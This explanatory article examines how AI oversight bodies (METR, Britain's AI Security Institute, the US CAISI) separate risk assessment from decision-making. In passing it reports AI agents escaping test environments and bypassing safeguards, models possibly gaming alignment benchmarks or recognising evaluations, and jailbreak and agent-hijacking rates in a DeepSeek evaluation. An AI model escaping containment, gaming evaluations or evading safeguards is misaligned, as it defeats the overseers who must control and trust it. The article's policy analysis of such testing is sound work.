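# Separating risk assessment from decision-making in AI oversight bodies

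## Assessing a risk, deciding about it and telling the public

AI oversight bodies are public organisations that examine the most capable AI models, often called frontier models, for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Governments began setting them up in 2023. Some only test models and report the results, while others can also order a company to act. If a government tester finds, in the weeks before a new model's launch, that the model could help an attacker break into computer networks, someone has to decide whether the company may release it, and someone has to decide whether to tell the public. Governments disagree about whether the tester should make either decision.

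Specialists divide the work of dealing with a risk into three tasks. Risk assessment means estimating how likely and how severe a harm is, and how certain the estimate is. Risk management means deciding what to do about the risk, weighing costs, benefits, law and public values. Risk communication means telling the public and others about the risk and what the authorities are doing about it. The first two terms get their standard meaning from the Red Book, a 1983 American report on how federal agencies should handle hazards such as toxic chemicals. The assessor makes the estimate, and the decision-maker has the authority to act on it. A combined body is an organisation that does all three tasks.

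Suppose the tester finds that volunteers with little hacking experience broke into a practice network in six of twenty attempts with the model's help, and in one of twenty without it. The assessor then has to ask whether real networks are as weak as the practice one, how many people would try to break in, whether they could get the same help from a model already on sale, and how much harm a successful break-in would do. The answer will probably be a range of outcomes, perhaps more successful attacks on small firms and a small, very uncertain chance of a serious attack on a hospital.

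The decision-maker takes that estimate and chooses what to do. The launch could go ahead, or wait until software makers have repaired the flaws that the model exploits. The company could sell only to vetted customers, or add stronger filters. The decision-maker must also weigh things that the assessor did not have to consider. Defenders could use the same model to find holes in their own systems. A delay costs the company money and may help a foreign rival. The government may have no legal power to block the launch. Two ministers could accept the same estimate and choose differently without either making a mistake.

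Communication is needed during both assessment and decision-making. The owners of vulnerable networks need technical detail quickly, but a full public account of the method would teach attackers how to use it. The speaker also has to make clear which parts of the message are findings and which are policy. The statement "The model is safe to release" combines the two, because it contains an estimate of the danger and an unstated view of how much danger is acceptable.

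Separating assessment from decision can mean keeping the finding and the decision visibly distinct in the reasoning and on paper, even inside one body (conceptual separation), or giving the two jobs to different bodies (organisational separation). Either can exist without the other. In *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, Behrens and Özcan describe how the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission sets the acceptable level of risk, licenses reactors and inspects them, so a single agency holds most of the power. But its limit is a public number. Operators must show that the chance of damage to the reactor core is below 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year. The French limit is 1 in 100,000. A reactor with an estimated chance of 1 in 20,000 therefore passes in the United States and fails in France, and anyone can see that the two countries disagree only about the limit.

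Conversely, a testing institute with no legal powers is organisationally separate from the decision-maker, but it still confuses assessing a risk with deciding about it if it writes "safe to release" in its report.

Much of the dispute over AI testers mixes up two concerns. One is that officials will hide a value judgement inside a technical finding, which a rule requiring the assessment to be published as a separate document could largely address. The other is that a minister will pressure the scientists. A separate document isn't enough to prevent that, and a second organisation is probably needed.

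### What a test of an AI model shows

The usual government assessor of AI risk is an AI safety institute, which tests advanced AI models and studies their risks, usually without power to regulate. Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, counted seven jurisdictions with such a body or something close to it. They called the British, American and Japanese institutes the first wave, meaning technical government bodies with a clear remit for the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. The European Union's AI Office does similar testing but also regulates the Union's AI market.

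Safety evaluations are central to the first-wave institutes' work. An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards work. Private organisations also run evaluations, and their published results give a good idea of what these tests can and cannot establish.

Ability is the easiest of these to measure, but tests can still fail to show how much a model can do. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, tested Claude Mythos 5, a model from the American company Anthropic, before its release in June 2026. METR gave the model 38 of its hardest software tasks to find a quick upper limit on the model's abilities. The model solved some that no public model METR had tested had ever solved, and METR (2026) reported that the tasks were not hard enough to provide an upper limit. A test that a model mostly passes sets only a lower limit on its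 abilities. METR still judged that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this judgment on background trends and some extra information from Anthropic as well as its own tests.

Behaviour is harder to assess, because a model may behave well only because it is being tested. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) notes that companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, which are meant to show whether a model acts as its developers intend, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training taught the model to game them. In Cotra's view, there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to escape human control. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that the company's models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes.

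A more mundane weakness of safeguard tests is that a safeguard can pass in the laboratory and be missing in practice. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about that document for security specialists, noted that Anthropic had disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, the automatic filters for dangerous content, which nobody at the company had noticed earlier. The disclosure led Anthropic to revise its assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons.

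Even a perfect evaluation would leave out most of what a risk estimate needs. The tester in the opening example learned how much the model helps volunteers in a practice network. They did not learn how many people would try it on a real one, or what the damage would be. A standard method in cybersecurity, Factor Analysis of Information Risk, makes the missing pieces explicit by breaking risk into how often attackers act, how vulnerable the target is and how much each success costs. In its simplest form:

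expected yearly loss = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × loss per success

In an invented example, forty groups a year try a certain kind of break-in, and each success costs £2 million. If the success rate is one in twenty without the model and six in twenty with it, the model raises the expected loss from £4 million a year to £24 million. If the easier attack also raises the number of groups to 200, the expected loss is £120 million. If there are still forty groups but defenders use the same model to repair their systems and push the success rate back to one in twenty, the expected loss returns to £4 million. The test result is the same in all three cases with the model. It is also uncertain, since six successes in twenty attempts are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 12% to 54%.

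In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) argue that estimating risk from AI requires tracing how harm would come about, not just measuring what a model can do in isolation. They also describe limits in the available tools. Engineers learned to put numbers on rare disasters with the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which broke a nuclear accident down into smaller failures, gave each a probability and combined them. That works when people can list the ways a machine might fail, but general-purpose AI operates in open-ended settings, and its errors can be hard to spot. The cybersecurity method is limited because it was designed for human attackers with fairly stable habits. Some versions also treat the factors as nearly independent, whereas the later steps of a real attack depend on the earlier ones. Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked probabilities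 that analysts can update as evidence arrives, handle that dependence better, but they need well-calibrated numbers from experts, which are difficult to get.

Testing cannot determine what level of harm is acceptable, so someone has to choose it, as the French and American nuclear regulators did. Behrens and Özcan found that in nuclear energy, food, medicines and aviation, government agencies commonly set that level and companies must show that they meet it. In AI, they found that companies mainly govern themselves and that government oversight rests mostly on voluntary commitments.

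### An assessor without power: METR and Anthropic

METR's work on Anthropic's own risk assessment shows what an assessor can achieve when someone else has sole control of the decision. Like a first-wave safety institute, METR can examine and report but cannot forbid anything, though it is not a government body.

One part of Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, deals with misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from "very low" in its previous report. It argued, among other things, that the models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably catch much of the remaining danger.

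In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on October 20, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave as their best guess that the risk was low. They agreed with Anthropic for a narrower reason than its own. They were reassured mainly by the models' limited abilities, and much less by the safeguards or the training meant to align the models. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods used would detect a higher risk. This matters to anyone who has to act on the review, because reassurance based on limited ability weakens as models become more capable.

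The terms of the work limited what METR could see and publish. The reviewers relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers made only minor edits after the company's comments, without changing their conclusions. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of its report led Jurkovic and colleagues to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, but readers can't check this judgement without those examples.

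In October 2026 Anthropic gave METR staff employee-level access to its internal systems, which raised questions about independence and transparency, as Abdullahi (2026) noted in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*. The first results, released on November 5, covered how much AI was speeding up AI research inside the company. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR share its highest-level conclusions freely but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." That is a respectable reason, but even with METR's closer access, the public still cannot check the conclusions. METR was allowed to disclose that redactions had taken place and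 whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

An assessor in this position can disagree in public, and METR has done so more than once. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), also from November 5, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but added that those models had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold Anthropic had set for itself. In its May review of Anthropic's previous report, METR (2026) accepted that the risk of catastrophe from one model automating research was very low, but found Anthropic's evidence for this inadequate. Part of that evidence was a staff survey with a small sample, in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's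 evidence alone. It could recommend better surveys, but Anthropic decided whether to run them.

### The case for splitting and the case for combining

One argument for giving assessment and decision to different bodies is that decision-makers may be tempted to distort the assessment. An official who has promised a launch date, or who must defend a ban in court, knows which estimate would be convenient. A separate assessor has no decision to defend and so has less reason to bend a finding to fit one. If the government makes an unpopular choice, people who distrust the choice can still trust the testers. Companies may also be more open with a tester who cannot punish them, although Araujo and colleagues reported a concern that close relations with industry might affect the institutes' impartiality. Finally, how much danger a country should accept in return for the benefits of a new model is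 a political question, which a minister should answer because voters can remove a minister but not the head of a laboratory. METR's president took a similar view of the assessor's job in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026), telling senators that policymakers needed reliable, factual information about what people had observed from AI systems.

Supporters of a combined body argue that there is too little time to divide the work. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1, a later Anthropic model, before its release, it had access for testing over ten business days. If a second agency must then learn and debate what the first one found, the model may be on sale before anyone decides. The people who ran the tests also know their weak points best, such as tasks that were too easy to reveal a limit, and a summary for a minister may well omit them. Jackson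 and colleagues doubt that assessment can be cleanly separated from decision-making, because they think the questions of who builds a risk model and how open it should be cannot be neatly separated from its technical design. With two bodies, the testers can also say that deciding was not their job, and the minister can say that the warning was unclear. A single body with both jobs cannot shift the blame in this way, and it can act on its findings without anyone else's permission. METR publicly reported in May that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, but a regulator with the same finding could have demanded better evidence before the next model's release.

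## A British institute that tests AI models but does not regulate them

METR tests Anthropic's models on terms Anthropic sets. Britain's AI Security Institute is backed by a government, but it also sees unreleased models only because companies choose to show them. It grew out of a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), Sunak recalled that the pace of development "was surprising even to them". That year the government put an initial £100 million into a Frontier AI Taskforce. In November, at a summit of world leaders at Bletchley Park, Sunak announced its permanent successor, the AI Safety Institute.

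### What the founding paper permits and rules out

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), which ministers presented to Parliament as command paper CP 960, gives the institute three jobs: testing advanced AI systems, doing basic research on AI safety, and passing information between government, companies, academics and the public. It states that the institute "is not a regulator and will not determine government regulation", does not aim to designate any AI system as "safe", and has no responsibility for release decisions. The paper's definitions add that an evaluation is not a pass/fail test and sets no conditions for putting a model on the market.

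The institute's founding paper separates assessment from decision in two ways. Staff are not supposed to include a verdict such as "safe to release" in their findings, and the paper gives the institute no authority to act on such a verdict.

The department chose not to have the institute certify models as safe partly because it accepted that evaluations might not reveal the full limits of a model's abilities or prove that its safeguards work, and a body that cannot establish that a model is safe should not certify it. A government certificate would also have allowed a developer whose model later caused harm to point to the state's approval.

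Why have a government tester at all, if it decides nothing? The department's answer was that most evaluations took place inside the large AI companies, where neither governments nor anyone else outside could verify the results. It also argued that only governments can run tests that touch on national security, because these require very sensitive knowledge. The first tests were to cover four areas:

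- abilities that help people misuse AI, such as for cybercrime or chemical weapons
- effects on society, including bias, manipulation and harm to democracy
- the strength of safeguards
- loss of control, for example through models that deceive their operators or copy themselves

The paper is less specific about who speaks to the public. It calls the institute's tests an "early warning system" for some of the most worrying risks, and says the institute will share findings with policymakers, regulators, companies, other governments and the public. But it qualifies much of this sharing with the words "as appropriate". It does not require the institute to publish any given result, set a deadline for doing so, or specify who must be told first. If the institute finds something alarming, it therefore has to decide, alone or with its ministers, whether to raise the alarm.

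Access to models was voluntary from the start. The companies had promised the taskforce priority access to their systems, and the department said it would "seek" the same for the institute. Three years later, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) note in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute still has no legal power to make a company share a model, and they describe its access to unreleased models as under threat. They also think it has been highly effective. They say it has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release, recruited leading technical staff on lower pay than companies offer, and been a template for similar bodies in ten other countries.

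### A tester inside a ministry

The AI Security Institute describes itself as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. A directorate is part of a ministry, so ministers control its budget and remit. The institute is therefore much less organisationally separate from the ministry than an agency with its own board and Act of Parliament would be.

The founding paper separated the job of testing AI from the job of promoting it, though both remained in the same department under the same ministers. The taskforce had also been responsible for finding new uses for AI in public services and strengthening Britain's AI capabilities. When its researchers became the institute, those jobs stayed with the department's policy staff. The paper still presents the institute's work as a way to increase the use of AI in Britain.

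In other respects the institute has moved closer to decision-makers. In May 2026 its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also an AI adviser to the then Prime Minister, Keir Starmer. In September, under his successor Andy Burnham, the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that Leung would combine the new post with that of security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce. Because Leung knows the tests, this partly answers one objection to separate bodies, that summaries written for ministers leave out the tests' weak points. But the same person reports findings in one role and advises on what to do about them in the other, and outsiders cannot tell whether the second role influences the first.

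Parliament has also had trouble arranging to meet the institute. In September 2026 a committee complained, in a letter published by UK Parliament, that its July request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. The date it was then given fell in a recess, when members would be away. The institute appeared before MPs on 13 October, on a panel with senior government officials.

### From "Safety" to "Security"

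The department, under Technology Secretary Peter Kyle, renamed the institute and narrowed its remit in 2025. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* dates the announcement to 14 February. According to the press release, quoted in Transformer's *The AI Security era has begun*, the institute would concentrate on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

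Bias had been on the institute's list in 2023, under effects on society. The change removed no powers, because the institute had none, and it kept the more speculative dangers within the institute's remit. Ian Hogarth, who chaired the institute, said it would continue to take seriously the problem of keeping control of very capable systems. Kyle made a similar point in a letter to both Houses. Some research on social effects also continued. The institute has since published large experiments on how AI models persuade people, a subject from the 2023 list that also bears on security.

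AI Now objected to what it saw as a shift in the government's focus towards military and security uses of frontier AI, citing the institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science organisation. It argued that these systems bring security risks of their own.

The renaming shows that ministers can limit the institute's work on biased models without altering its findings, by deciding that it will no longer concentrate on bias. Neither publishing assessments nor banning the phrase "safe to release" can prevent this. Choosing what to test is partly a matter of values, and elected ministers have a good claim to make that choice. But an assessor is independent only within its current remit if a minister can rewrite that remit in a press release.

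### One evaluation, from test to action

When a developer keeps a model on its own servers, it is the natural first recipient of test results. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, described the usual process in the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The institute works directly with developers to test leading systems and to find and fix vulnerabilities before the systems are widely used. This does not require a minister to act, and the public may never hear about the flaw.

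One of the institute's 2026 evaluations did not fit this pattern. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared the hacking abilities of closed models, whose developers control access to them, and open-weight models. Developers of open-weight models publish the numbers that make the models work, so anyone can download a copy, run it and strip out its safeguards. The institute found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

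Suppose a company releases a closed model in January with a dangerous new ability to break into networks. With the 2025 gap, defenders could expect a freely available equivalent between July and November. With the newer gap, they could expect one between May and August. The two ranges overlap, so the change may be smaller than the headline figures suggest, and similar test scores do not mean similar numbers of real attacks. Still, the measurement helps estimate how long the owners of vulnerable systems have before the restrictions on a closed model stop protecting them.

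The institute did not need a company's permission to test models that anyone can download. But the usual remedy was unavailable, because a developer cannot recall copies that are already on other people's machines. Network owners were the people most able to respond to the result, so publishing it mattered more than it would have for a closed model.

Ministers could mostly only advise. In April 2026 two ministers told business leaders in an open letter, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), that new AI models were becoming able to do hacking work that used to require rare expertise, and that firms had to respond differently. In October Narayan said openly distributed models made it impossible for Britain to be "an isolated island", and pointed to international agreement. An institute finding of this kind can inform both messages, but it does not trigger any action, because no British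 rule specifies what must happen when the gap falls below some number of months.

The AI Security Institute's broader publications also provide evidence for risk assessments without making them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracks, among other things, how models compare with PhD-level experts at writing laboratory protocols in chemistry and biology, and how they do on simplified tasks in AI research and in copying themselves to other computers. The government said in its press release that the report was neither a prediction nor an assessment of real-world risks.

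### The report that may not recommend

The institute also hosts the secretariat of the International AI Safety Report, a review of the science that grew out of the Bletchley Park summit. The British government commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, to chair the writing group, with an advisory panel of representatives from the countries at the summit. Under the 2023 command paper, the report summarises existing research to help governments make policy, but "will not make policy or regulatory recommendations".

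The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) illustrates the rule. According to the update, at least twelve companies had frontier safety frameworks, which set out the tests and precautions a developer intends to apply as its models improve. The number had more than doubled in 2025. The update also reports that watermarking and similar techniques can help researchers trace AI-generated content if people use them properly and consistently. It does not recommend that governments make the frameworks compulsory or require watermarks.

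This restraint is meant to let governments that disagree about whether to regulate AI accept the same description of the evidence. A minister who rejects a policy then has no reason to reject the science too. Kyle used the report in this way in 2025. He cited its warning that risks may come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them, then drew his own conclusion about what the government must not ignore.

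The report still involves judgement despite the rule. Someone has to choose which risks get a chapter, and under the command paper the report is also meant to identify priorities for research, which is a recommendation about how to spend money. The rule also leaves more work to readers in ministries. They have to decide whether twelve companies with frameworks is encouraging or alarming, which depends on how many companies ought to have one and whether they keep their promises.

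### The autumn of 2026

Pressure to give someone real powers grew quickly after July 2026, when several OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped the limits of a test. In a letter of 4 September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), the chair of the House of Commons science committee asked Narayan whether companies' voluntary commitments were still sufficient. Ten days later, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights complained that many regulators deal with some of the harms from AI but no single body co-ordinates them. Woollacott's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (2026) reported that the committee wanted a new oversight body "with teeth". The committee's worries included sexualised deepfakes, the profiling of prisoners and the automated flagging of workers for discipline, most of which the renamed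 institute does not test for.

On 12 October Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, promised to "legislate wherever necessary" and gave the institute a large part in shaping technical standards. The minister praised its hundred or so technical experts and compared the present with 1833, when Parliament created an inspectorate of four people to enforce factory law in thousands of mills, because earlier laws had achieved little without enforcement. The comparison is good but awkward for the institute, whose experts have no law to enforce and enter companies by invitation.

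A clause proposed that month for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill concerned inspecting and testing AI companies. The day after Narayan's speech, the Commons business committee heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns, then from four AI companies, then from the institute. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee said in *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) that it would judge the protections proposed for the bill against this evidence, including evidence on how companies test for safety and report incidents.

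The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* on 18 November 2026. The report, by Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat MPs, first argues that Britain will gain economically from AI only if people use it, and that people will not use it widely if they do not trust it. It says recent incidents, in which AI agents broke out of test environments, got into government systems and bypassed safeguards, have damaged that trust.

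The MPs then listed ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. Five concern finding things out:

- legal powers to obtain access to models
- independent checks on companies' safety claims
- safety evidence before release
- compulsory reporting of incidents
- protection for whistleblowers

Four concern deciding and acting:

- a definition of the harms and of the risks that are acceptable
- controls on training and on the use of models inside companies, including containment that someone can enforce
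- a power to stop
- stronger safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse, such as open-weight models

The tenth is liability and redress for people who suffer harm.

The committee held that the government should decide how much risk is acceptable, and proposed a regulator, separate from the institute, to apply that standard to companies. The institute would still assess risk, as it did under the founding paper's 2023 design, which left decisions to the companies. Without a government standard, a regulator with the power to stop a company would have to invent one each time it used that power.

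Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, described the institute as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grew louder. The institute's next intervention made that position more difficult.

### The letter of 29 November

On Sunday 29 November, the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, and its director of research, Nate Burnikell, wrote to the Prime Minister about recursive self-improvement, the prospect of AI systems building better AI systems without human involvement (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). Burnham asked the institute to publish the four-page letter, and both the institute and Number 10 did so the next day, as he appeared before a committee of senior MPs.

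They observe that AI companies now use AI to build their next models, and that there is evidence this is speeding up development. They say "there is no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. They also forecast that, on the current course, AI abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They introduce this forecast, quoted by Self (2026) in *Burnham*, with the words "We believe, though remain highly uncertain". All of this is risk assessment, in which they state their uncertainty but give no probability.

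In their final point, De Zoete and Burnikell went further, writing that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration might become available only once the acceleration was under way. This is still an assessment of evidence, but anyone who reads it in Number 10 will also take it as a warning that waiting for proof could mean acting too late. In the passages that Burnham read to MPs, and those that Self and The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quoted, the directors did not ask for a law, a pause or new powers for the institute, and left the remedy to the Prime Minister.

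On the same day, the AI Security Institute published its *Technical primer*, a background explanation for general readers that is more even-handed in tone. The *Technical primer* notes that people still set research priorities and judge results, and that progress could slow down as well as speed up. It also discusses steps developers could take and the kinds of evidence outsiders would need to follow what is happening. Setting out options without choosing between them is as close as an assessor can get to giving advice while leaving the decision to someone else.

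Burnham quoted the directors' sentence to MPs, including its caveat, but in the same session also said, in stronger language, that the world was "approaching a dangerous tipping point". Burnham then set out the government's policy, proposing four principles for an international agreement during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. They covered human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and misuse. A new cabinet committee on AI, chaired by the Prime Minister, would follow. Burnham had also spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind the day before the directors signed their letter, so the institute was one of several groups the Prime Minister heard from that weekend.

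Burnham also told MPs that day that there had been more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. This figure reflects how often attackers act and did not come from testing a model, whereas the institute's hacking evaluations measure what a model can do. A government needs both kinds of information, but a listener could easily have taken them for a single finding.

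In this episode, the British arrangement worked much as its designers intended. Scientists gave an uncomfortable estimate, the public saw it within a day, and an elected politician took responsibility for the response. But the letter came out because Burnham wanted it out. The founding paper gives the institute no right to publish over a minister's objection, so a Prime Minister who found the same four pages inconvenient could have withheld them. The institute's American counterpart has lost its right to publish.

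### Should the tester get powers?

The British dispute is about whether the institute itself should be able to require or forbid actions by AI companies. Nobody in it defends relying entirely on the companies' good intentions.

The main argument against giving the institute regulatory powers is that it would lose the companies' trust. The 2023 paper described the institute as a "trusted intermediary" that could pass information between companies and government. An engineer who thinks a safeguard is weak may tell a visiting researcher, but may call a lawyer first if the researcher can issue a fine. The institute's record partly supports this argument, because companies have given it early access to models and it has found dozens of flaws in them. But companies have other reasons to co-operate. They get expert testing informed by secret government knowledge, and they can cite the arrangement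 when someone proposes a law. It is hard to know how much of the access depends on the institute's lack of powers, because no one has tried the alternative in Britain.

Staffing is a second worry. The AI Security Institute says it was set up to be like "a startup in the government", and it competes for people who could earn more elsewhere. Researchers who joined to study models may not want to write enforcement notices and defend them in court. The founding paper also included plans for companies to lend staff to the institute, which would create a conflict of interest if the institute could punish the lender's rivals.

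One argument for giving the institute powers is that a company can ignore findings it dislikes. The 2023 paper expressed the hope that companies would respond to the institute's results and act where governments identified risks, but it does not oblige them to. A company can release a model over the institute's objections or stop sharing models before release, and a company with a worrying model has the strongest reason to stop sharing.

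The committee's plan for a separate regulator only partly addresses the objection about trust. The institute's researchers would not issue fines, but if the regulator relies on the institute's tests, companies will know that what they show a researcher may soon reach an inspector.

A narrower step would be to give the institute a legal right to test models but no say over their release. Some engineers would probably become more guarded, but the institute could still test a model even if its developer no longer wanted to co-operate. That matters if access is as fragile as Cavanaugh and Camilleri believe. Ministers or a regulator would still have to decide what to do about the results.

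## An American testing centre told to stop publishing

The American counterpart of Britain's institute is a small office in the Department of Commerce that tests AI models but has no power over them. In June 2026, White House officials reportedly told it to stop publishing its reports on models. Three days after that news came out, the government forced a company to withdraw two models, acting on a report from Amazon rather than its own testers.

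### Three names in three years

President Joe Biden's administration created the office in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement. Like the British institute, it had access to unreleased models only through voluntary agreements with companies, and it signed the first of these with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024.

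The institute nearly lost its staff when Donald Trump returned to office. On his first day, the government's personnel office suggested that agencies consider dismissing probationary employees, who are mostly recent hires without full job protection. Hyperdimensional's early 2025 essay *On the US AI Safety Institute* pointed out that this group included almost everyone at the institute. The dismissals did not happen. The essay argued for keeping the institute and increasing its budget because the government needs to know what determined attackers could do with a frontier model. It also argued that most worries about government overreach did not apply, because the institute had no regulatory powers. Opponents of regulation could accept an assessor without such powers, but this did not protect the institute from the threat of dismissals.

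On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) described it in the headline as "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". According to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025), the centre would pay more attention to the potential of commercial AI while still evaluating safety and vulnerabilities. Trump's AI Action Plan then directed it to compare American systems with those of adversaries, track the spread of foreign models and publish evaluations of Chinese ones. The centre therefore had to assess the competition between countries while helping the United States to win it.

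The centre's access to companies grew in 2026. In May it announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported. It had also renegotiated the OpenAI and Anthropic agreements to fit its new instructions from Lutnick and the Action Plan. All five companies took part voluntarily.

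The centre's funding and leadership did not keep pace. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, put its allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since also served as acting director. By the autumn the centre had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence".

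### The DeepSeek evaluation

The centre's best-known report shows what happens when a government issues an assessment and a political message together. On 30 September 2025 it published an evaluation of DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose open-weight models anyone can download. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks, some of them public and others built by the centre with universities and federal agencies. The staff ran downloaded copies of the DeepSeek models rather than using the company's own service, as Ticong (2025) explained in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. The results therefore describe the models themselves, and DeepSeek's app might behave differently.

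The main findings were:

- **Ability:** the best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where it solved over 20% more tasks.
- **Cost:** one American model performed about as well as the best DeepSeek model for 35% less, on average, across 13 benchmarks.
- **Hijacking:** AI agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from the user's task.
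- **Jailbreaking:** with a common technique for getting round safeguards, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models.
- **Propaganda:** DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives.
- **Use:** downloads of DeepSeek models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025.

The jailbreaking result is the easiest to interpret, because the release gives both rates. The hijacking result is harder, because "twelve times as likely" could mean 12% against 1% or 60% against 5%, and a business deciding whether to let an agent read its email would want to know which. The cost result concerns one American model out of four, so it does not show that American models are generally cheaper. The safeguards of any open-weight model, including the American gpt-oss, matter less than these figures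 suggest, since a determined attacker can remove them.

Lutnick's statement comes before these figures in the release. He said the report was clear that "American AI dominates", and that DeepSeek's weakness showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". The centre had tested one Chinese company's models, which is not enough to support a claim about all foreign AI. A benchmark also cannot establish that using a model is shortsighted. A laboratory that runs DeepSeek on an isolated computer to summarise published papers faces little danger from hijacked email agents, and may reasonably value being able to run it without paying anyone.

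The release attributes the statement to Lutnick, so a careful reader can tell his conclusion from the centre's findings. But both reached the public in one document under one headline, which gives anyone who distrusts Lutnick a reason to distrust the 94% figure too, although his opinion has no bearing on the test result.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator, has defended the report. In a June 2026 letter (Office of Senator Budd, 2026), he praised the centre for publishing flaws in DeepSeek's models so that researchers and businesses could avoid "unsafe Chinese platforms". Budd thus drew a verdict on safety from the test results. Under its founding paper, Britain's institute is not supposed to do this. Sceptics can object to the choice of subject, because the Action Plan required published evaluations of Chinese models, so the centre would have had to examine DeepSeek whatever its scientists thought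 most urgent. If the government publishes its rivals' weaknesses but not those of American companies, the public could get a lopsided picture even if every number is right.

The centre's later work addresses the possible complaint that a hostile tester might run a Chinese model badly. In its May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4, CAISI used the developer's recommended settings and reproduced one of the developer's own benchmark results to rule out errors in its set-up. It concluded that American models tend to lead Chinese ones by about eight months. This is more useful than "dominates" because a later test can contradict it.

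### The June order and the publication halt

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on advanced AI and security. It asks companies to voluntarily give the government access to frontier models up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft had reportedly asked for 90 days. The order expressly does not authorise licensing, preclearance or permit requirements for AI models (Alston & Bird, 2026). The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) nevertheless saw it as the administration's first direct involvement in evaluating frontier models before release.

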